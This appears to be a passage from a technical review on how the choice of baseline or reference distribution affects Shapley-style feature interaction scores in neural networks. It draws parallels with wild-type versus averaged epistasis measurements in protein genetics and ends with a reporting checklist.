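This test favours the learned baseline, which was trained to make dividends small, because the ratio rewards small dividends. The two objectives differ, since training penalises effects among few features while the ratio includes sets of every size. But a baseline in a region where the network's output is flat would do well on both, even if no one would recognise it as the absence of the features.

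The ratio is computed from dividends, so it also needs its own baseline. If the zero baseline were used both to mask the image and to define the dividends, masking could only remove terms, and the exact ratio could not exceed 1. The ratio of 1.17 for zero replacement on MNIST therefore suggests that the dividends used a different baseline or that there was estimation error. If the dividends used the learned baseline, the learned masks had a further advantage by construction.

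Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the true baseline for a real image is usually unknown, so they also tested their method on formulas. It recovered 98% to 99% of the correct baseline values in 100 generated functions, and 87% to 92% in functions from earlier work. The starting values hardly affected the results. But they counted a baseline value as correct if the simplest way of writing the formula suggested it, so the experiment is good evidence that the method finds sparse baselines but can't show that sparse baselines are true.

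One example from Ren and colleagues contains the term $-1.98x_6(x_4-0.94)$, with both features equal to 1. From the baseline they consider correct, 0.94 for feature 4 and 0 for feature 6, the term is a single interaction of −0.12, and feature 6 gets half of it. From a zero baseline, feature 6 has a main effect of 1.86 and the interaction is −1.98, so feature 6 has a Shapley value of +0.87. Ren and colleagues call a positive score wrong because the coefficient −1.98 is negative. But the term expands to $1.86x_6 - 1.98x_4x_6$, so restoring feature 6 while feature 4 is zero raises the output by 1.86.

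### Brevity as evidence

Using a single input as its own baseline gives the shortest list of interactions, because masking then changes nothing and every dividend except the constant is zero. Fitting one baseline to many inputs prevents this, but it favors values that are common in the data.

The logical AND of two independent bits, each 1 in 90% of inputs, shows the effect. The table gives the average number of nonzero terms per input.

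| Terms counted | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions only | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Interactions and main effects | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Interactions, main effects and constant | 0.81 | 1.21 |

If we count only interactions, $(1,1)$ is the better baseline, because the pair then interacts only when both bits are 0. Counting the constant as well reverses the choice. Ren and colleagues count the constant in their worked example but leave it out of the penalty they use in practice.

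Short descriptions can be useful, and a few dozen interactions that reproduce a network's outputs do capture how it responds to one kind of masking. But the full set of dividends reproduces the masked outputs under every baseline, so accuracy on those outputs doesn't favour a sparse one. A stronger test would take the short list of interactions from one baseline and use it to predict the network's outputs under other replacements. If sparse baselines did better at this, the brevity of their lists would count as evidence that they capture something real about the network.

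### A baseline at the decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing the baseline based on how people use the model's predictions. For example, a bank might refuse a loan when the predicted probability of default is above 0.5. A prediction of exactly 0.5 gives the bank no reason to decide either way, so the paper treats this value, called the neutrality value, as the absence of information. The baseline should then be an input for which the network outputs that value.

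Usually many inputs satisfy this condition, and they can give very different interactions. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2$, the threshold is 1 and the input is $(2,2)$:

| Baseline with output 1 | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 0.25) | −0.5 | 7 | −3.5 |

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice of baseline with a fairness rule. The baseline must set every feature to the same percentile $p$ of its own distribution, or to $1-p$ if the model's output falls as the feature rises. For a single-layer network, increasing $p$ from 0 to 1 moves the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so the output must equal the neutrality value at some $p$.

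The rule makes the result depend on the data, even when the model, threshold and input stay the same. If both features in the example are uniform between 0 and 4, the fair baseline is $(1,1)$ and the interaction is 1. If feature 1 is uniform between 0 and 8 and feature 2 between 0 and 2, the fair baseline is $(2,0.5)$ and the interaction is 0.

Finding a baseline is harder for deeper networks. Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output, treating each unit as a small single-layer network, and get a separate baseline for every copy of every first-layer unit. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each requires 100 baselines, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers. This is a serious drawback for measuring interactions, because the same feature can have different replacement values in different copies, so a masked evaluation need not correspond to any input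 that the original network could receive.

The experimental results are mixed. Izzo and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its performance fell. On 100 synthetic datasets, averaging over the data gave the best rankings, followed by the zero and neutral baselines. On a sample of credit card clients, the neutral baseline did best. It was also the only baseline for which the model's confidence always fell steadily to zero as they removed features. But if they removed each feature by setting it to its neutral baseline value, the confidence had to end at zero, because they chose that baseline to give zero confidence.

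A different lender with a threshold of 0.2 would get different interactions from the same network. Supporters of the neutral baseline can accept this because the two lenders are making different decisions. But the baseline is then a property of the decision rather than the network, and it can't be used for a model that has no threshold. Izzo and colleagues leave regression, where the output is a quantity such as a price, to future work.

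### The contrast the user has in mind

People who ask why something happened often mean "why this rather than that?" If an explanation should answer the question asked, the baseline should be the alternative the person has in mind. Merrick and Taly's advice to read scores as contrasts fits this view. Herren and colleagues also treat the reference distribution as the user's decision, and point out that many users make it unknowingly by accepting a software package's defaults.

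Suppose a model computes a house's price as its area times the local price per square metre. A 100-square-metre house in a district where the local price is 5 costs 500. Its owner may ask why it costs more than the neighbour's 80-square-metre house, which costs 400. Area accounts for the whole difference of 100, and the interaction is zero. A buyer may instead compare it with an 80-square-metre house in a town where the local price is 3. The difference of 260 consists of 60 from area, 160 from the local price, and an interaction of 40. Both explanations are correct, but neither would answer the other person's question.

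One objection is that even a sensible baseline can produce unrealistic masked inputs. If the input is a pregnant woman and the baseline is a man, replacing only the sex feature means evaluating the network on a pregnant man.

The freedom to choose a baseline can also be abused. A feature that already has its baseline value takes part in no measured interaction, so a lender who compares a rejected woman only with other women will find no interactions involving sex, whatever the network does. Letting the person affected, or a regulator, choose the contrast would help, but it assumes that they understand what the choice does. Herren and colleagues cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values, which are simpler than interactions.

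### The reference as part of the question

Some argue that no baseline is correct because $v(S)$ is undefined until someone chooses replacement values for the features outside $S$. Different replacements give different values of $v(S)$, each of which accurately describes the network's outputs on particular inputs. Nothing in the weights of an ordinary network determines which replacement represents a feature's absence. On this view, asking how strongly features interact without specifying a baseline is like asking how far it is to Paris without specifying a starting point.

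For single-feature scores, Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers present the result as canonical or don't state which baseline they used. Otherwise, they regard it as how the method should behave. Aghilar and colleagues likewise say they do not claim a uniquely correct background distribution.

A reference can be wrong for a particular question. If a broken sensor reports zero, replacing its reading with the mean does not show what the network will do when the sensor breaks. Designers can also build a network in which a feature's absence has a definite meaning, as in HarsanyiNet. Some results, such as the zero interactions of an additive function, hold for every fixed baseline. The view that no baseline is correct is therefore most convincing when the network has no built-in meaning for absence and the claim is about how strong an interaction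 is.

Aghilar and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters in practice by comparing a background of uniformly random bits with one resampled from the data, using three synthetic datasets and five runs on each. The median relative change was 9.8% for redundancy and 5.4% for synergy. The mean absolute changes were 0.098 for redundancy and 0.105 for synergy, but they rose to 0.184 and 0.190 on the dataset with eight continuous features.

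This is a mild test because the bits in the parity problem that Aghilar and colleagues analyse are fair coin flips, so a background resampled from such data is almost the same as the uniform one. The larger changes occurred where the two backgrounds do differ. Switching from the uniform background to a zero baseline has a much greater effect. In three-bit parity, it reduces each feature's synergy from ½ to 0 at the input $(1,1,1)$, but raises the synergy of the first two features from ½ to 2 at $(1,1,0)$. The small percentages show that two similar references gave similar results, and a median can be small even when some individual scores change greatly.

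Aghilar and colleagues recommend choosing the background from knowledge of the domain, justifying it, comparing several plausible alternatives, and reporting how much the results change. Sarpong and Commey, in July 2026, proposed a longer checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function
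5. the path or the sampling of feature subsets
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. checks that the scores depend on what the model has learned
9. measures of faithfulness and stability
10. known ways in which the method can fail in that setting

They offer this as a proposal, not an agreed standard. A study can make the proposed disclosures and still use an unsuitable reference. One of their own examples uses a blurred image as the baseline, and blurring does not fully remove the original pixels.

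### Wild types and average backgrounds in genetics

Geneticists face the same problem when they measure epistasis, the interaction between mutations. They have the advantage that a mutation has an obvious absent state, which is the unmutated gene or protein, called the wild type. But they still disagree about which reference to use.

Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, compare two ways to define the effects and interactions of mutations. Biochemists usually measure mutations against the wild type, which amounts to using a fixed baseline and computing dividends. The other definition averages the effect of a mutation, or the mixed difference of a pair, over every combination of the other mutations, which amounts to using a uniform reference distribution, apart from scaling factors.

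Their first example is a protein that binds a short peptide, with one mutation in the peptide and two in the protein. Earlier work had measured the binding energy of all eight combinations. The interaction between the peptide mutation and one of the protein mutations is −2.33 kcal/mol in the wild type but only −0.67 when the other protein mutation is present. The average is −1.50, which equals the wild-type value plus half of the three-way interaction of 1.67. The peptide mutation weakens binding by 2.22 in the wild type but strengthens it by 1.54 when the other protein mutation is present, so its average effect is close to zero.

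In a potassium channel with four mutations, the choice of reference substantially changes the energy terms. The table gives their average absolute size.

| Number of mutations in the term | From the wild type | Averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.94 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 7.91 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 11.08 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 19.07 | 19.07 |

Measured from the wild type, there are large effects at every level. With averaging, almost everything is in the four-way interaction. (The four-way terms agree because there are no other mutations left to average over.)

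Poelwijk and colleagues generally prefer averaging, but they warn against averaging over every possible combination of mutations in a large protein. Most of those proteins would not work, so the average would be a poor guide to natural ones. A similar problem arises in neural networks when masked inputs are unlike the training data. For proteins, Poelwijk and colleagues suggest averaging over those that still function, for example by using related natural sequences.

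### Converting the coefficients for two mutations

With two mutations, the conversion between the two kinds of reference takes only a few lines. Let $x_i$ be 0 for the wild type and 1 for the mutant. Measured from the wild type, the outcome is

$$y = g_0 + g_1x_1 + g_2x_2 + g_{12}x_1x_2.$$

For the average background, code the wild type as −1 and the mutant as 1. With $s_i = 2x_i - 1$, the same outcome is

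$$y = f_0 + f_1s_1 + f_2s_2 + f_{12}s_1s_2.$$

Substituting $x_i = (1+s_i)/2$ into the first equation gives

$$f_{12} = \frac{g_{12}}{4}, \quad f_1 = \frac{g_1}{2}+\frac{g_{12}}{4}, \quad f_2 = \frac{g_2}{2}+\frac{g_{12}}{4}, \quad f_0 = g_0+\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}+\frac{g_{12}}{4}.$$

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) uses an example in which the outcome is 1 if both mutations are present and 0 otherwise. The last column below adds Poelwijk and colleagues' scaling, in which a term is the full change a mutation causes, averaged over backgrounds.

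| Term | From the wild type | Average background, coded −1 and 1 | Average background, full changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Mutation 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Mutation 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

All three columns describe the same four outcomes. In the first, the mutations appear to have only an interaction effect, while the other two also include main effects. Two of the columns share a reference and differ only in scale.

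Sparsity does not consistently favour either reference. The wild type gives the shorter list in this example, but averaging gives the shorter list for the potassium channel, where it leaves one dominant term.

### A dispute over how simple proteins are

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that most studies overestimate epistasis because they measure it from a chosen reference sequence, which makes measurement noise and local peculiarities look like widespread high-order interactions. They propose a "reference-free" method based on averages, and find simpler relationships when they reanalyse 20 protein datasets.

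Dupic and colleagues, whose own data were among the 20, replied to an earlier version. They agree that calculating wild-type coefficients by direct subtraction is risky, because each coefficient then depends on few measurements. But most of the original studies had fitted the coefficients to all the data by least squares. With this method, both codings give the same predictions, and each set of coefficients converts exactly into the other. They conclude that the disagreement about epistasis in these datasets comes largely from how people interpret the coefficients. The main exception is the new method's separate assumption that the measured trait is a nonlinear function of a simpler underlying one.

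Dupic and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, since the equivalence follows from algebra. They note that the equivalence fails if the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, because the penalty depends on the coding. The same problem should arise when fitting a sparse list of interactions to a neural network's masked outputs.

Choosing an average background can still be sensible for other reasons. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* argues that effects measured on one reference sequence are accurate for similar proteins but poor for other backgrounds. Measurement noise is a weaker reason to average in neural networks, because most return the same output every time they receive the same input.

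In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of baseline as a choice of coordinates. They borrow the term "gauge" from physics, where it describes quantities that can change without affecting any prediction. *GaugeFixer*, a software package for converting between coordinates, gives a minimal example with one position and two possible letters. A constant of 0 with effects of 0 and 2 makes the same predictions as a constant of 1 with effects of −1 and 1.

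Posfai and colleagues define a family of gauges, many of them specified by a probability distribution over sequences. Putting all the probability on the wild type gives the wild-type coefficients, and a uniform distribution gives the averaged ones. Distributions in between can focus on a region of interest and sometimes reveal a simpler model that is approximately correct there. However, the family excludes distributions with correlations between positions, and the choice of reference causes the most trouble in neural networks when inputs are correlated.

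The comparison with genetics is also limited by the number of values a feature can take. When each genetic position has two possible states, a complete set of measurements contains every outcome that any of these references needs, so changing the reference only recombines the same numbers. Most neural network features can take many values, so moving a baseline from 0 to 1 requires new outputs, which may come from a part of the input space where the network behaves differently. The choice of reference therefore determines which network behaviour we measure as well as how we describe it.

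### What to state when reporting an interaction

Sarpong and Commey wrote their checklist for scores of single features, and most of it applies to interactions too. A reader who wants to reproduce or compare an interaction needs some further details:

- The scale of the output, such as probability or log-odds, and the actual replacement values in stated units. "Zero baseline" is not enough if preprocessing has moved zero.
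- For a reference distribution, where the replacements come from, how many there are, whether they are whole rows or separate draws, and whether every $v(S)$ uses the same ones.
- Which other features are present, which interaction score is used and the largest set it reports, and any division or scaling.
- The outputs with neither feature, each feature alone, and both. These show whether a large interaction is offsetting large main effects.
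- Why the reference suits the question, ideally decided before seeing the results, and what the interaction becomes under at least one other reasonable reference.

For a simple model, this takes only a few lines. A report on the product $x_1x_2$ could read: "We explain the model's raw output at the input (2, 2). The baseline is (1, 1), in the original units, because we are comparing this case with a typical one. The output is 1 with both features at baseline, 2 with only the first or only the second feature kept at its input value, and 4 with both kept, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the interaction would be 4."
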